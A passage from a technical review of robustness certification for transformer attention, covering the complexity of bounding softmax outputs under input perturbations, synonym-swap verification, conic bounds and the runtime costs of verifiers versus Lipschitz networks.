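|---|---|
| Each score within its own interval, with fixed values | about the time needed to sort the tokens |
| The keys and values, with a fixed query | efficient |
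| Every token, within a list of substitutes | efficient |
| The query and a key, each within a box | NP-hard, even with two tokens |

The fixed-query case is easy because the problem splits into one small problem per token. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its contribution to the output. The output is at least λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ) · (hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

When the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximize the terms separately. It then searches for the largest λ that satisfies the inequality.

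Handling lists of substitutes, such as synonyms, takes one such search for each candidate query. A sentence of 20 words with five options each has about 95 trillion versions, but the calculation needs only about 500 scores. This makes synonym swaps tractable for one head in the first layer. In later layers, each token's vector depends on all the words, so a short list per token no longer covers the possible vectors.

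If the query and a key both vary within boxes, even an approximate answer can be too hard to compute efficiently. When the score between the two tokens can change by between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always come within 0.5% of the output's range unless P = NP. The theorem doesn't show that a typical trained head is this hard, and the question is open for Euclidean balls with more than two tokens. In the tests on GPT-2, however, in 94% of the cases with a 1% perturbation, the score could change by an amount for which every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads.

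These results weaken the case for replacing softmax to help bound propagation, because sparsemax, ReLU, sigmoid and linear attention all still multiply queries by keys. They don't weaken the case for replacing softmax to help exact solvers.

The conic bound strengthens the case for limiting how far the scores can move, because it is accurate when they move little. Havens and colleagues' projections and weight caps limit that movement. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* suggests that a developer could instead train with a penalty on the constant that governs the bound's error, because that constant is an explicit function of the head's weights. This would change the weights but leave the architecture as it is. The paper doesn't test how much the penalty would reduce accuracy.

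### The cost of each proof

Supporters of Lipschitz networks can reply that a verifier has to start again for every input, while a Lipschitz certificate takes only one run of the network. A verifier that checks one radius at a time also needs many attempts to find the largest radius it can prove. Liu and colleagues, for example, double the radius ε until the proof fails and then repeatedly halve the remaining interval.

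LiResNet checked 50,000 ImageNet images in under a minute. Vertex-Softmax needed 1.13 seconds per image for a one-block digit classifier, and at that rate 50,000 images would take 16 hours. At GenBaB's limit of 300 seconds per image, they could take up to 174 days. The networks and computers differ, but not nearly enough to explain these gaps.

Speed matters most when inputs arrive while the system is running. BuFFeT took 281 seconds on average to find the radius for one word of a film review with TinyBERT, which is far too long for a live service. But a developer can run the proofs for a fixed set of test cases overnight.

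A fast method can still certify fewer images, and LoFAST certified fewer than α,β-CROWN at the smallest radius. LiResNet is fast and has high certified accuracy, but it has no attention.
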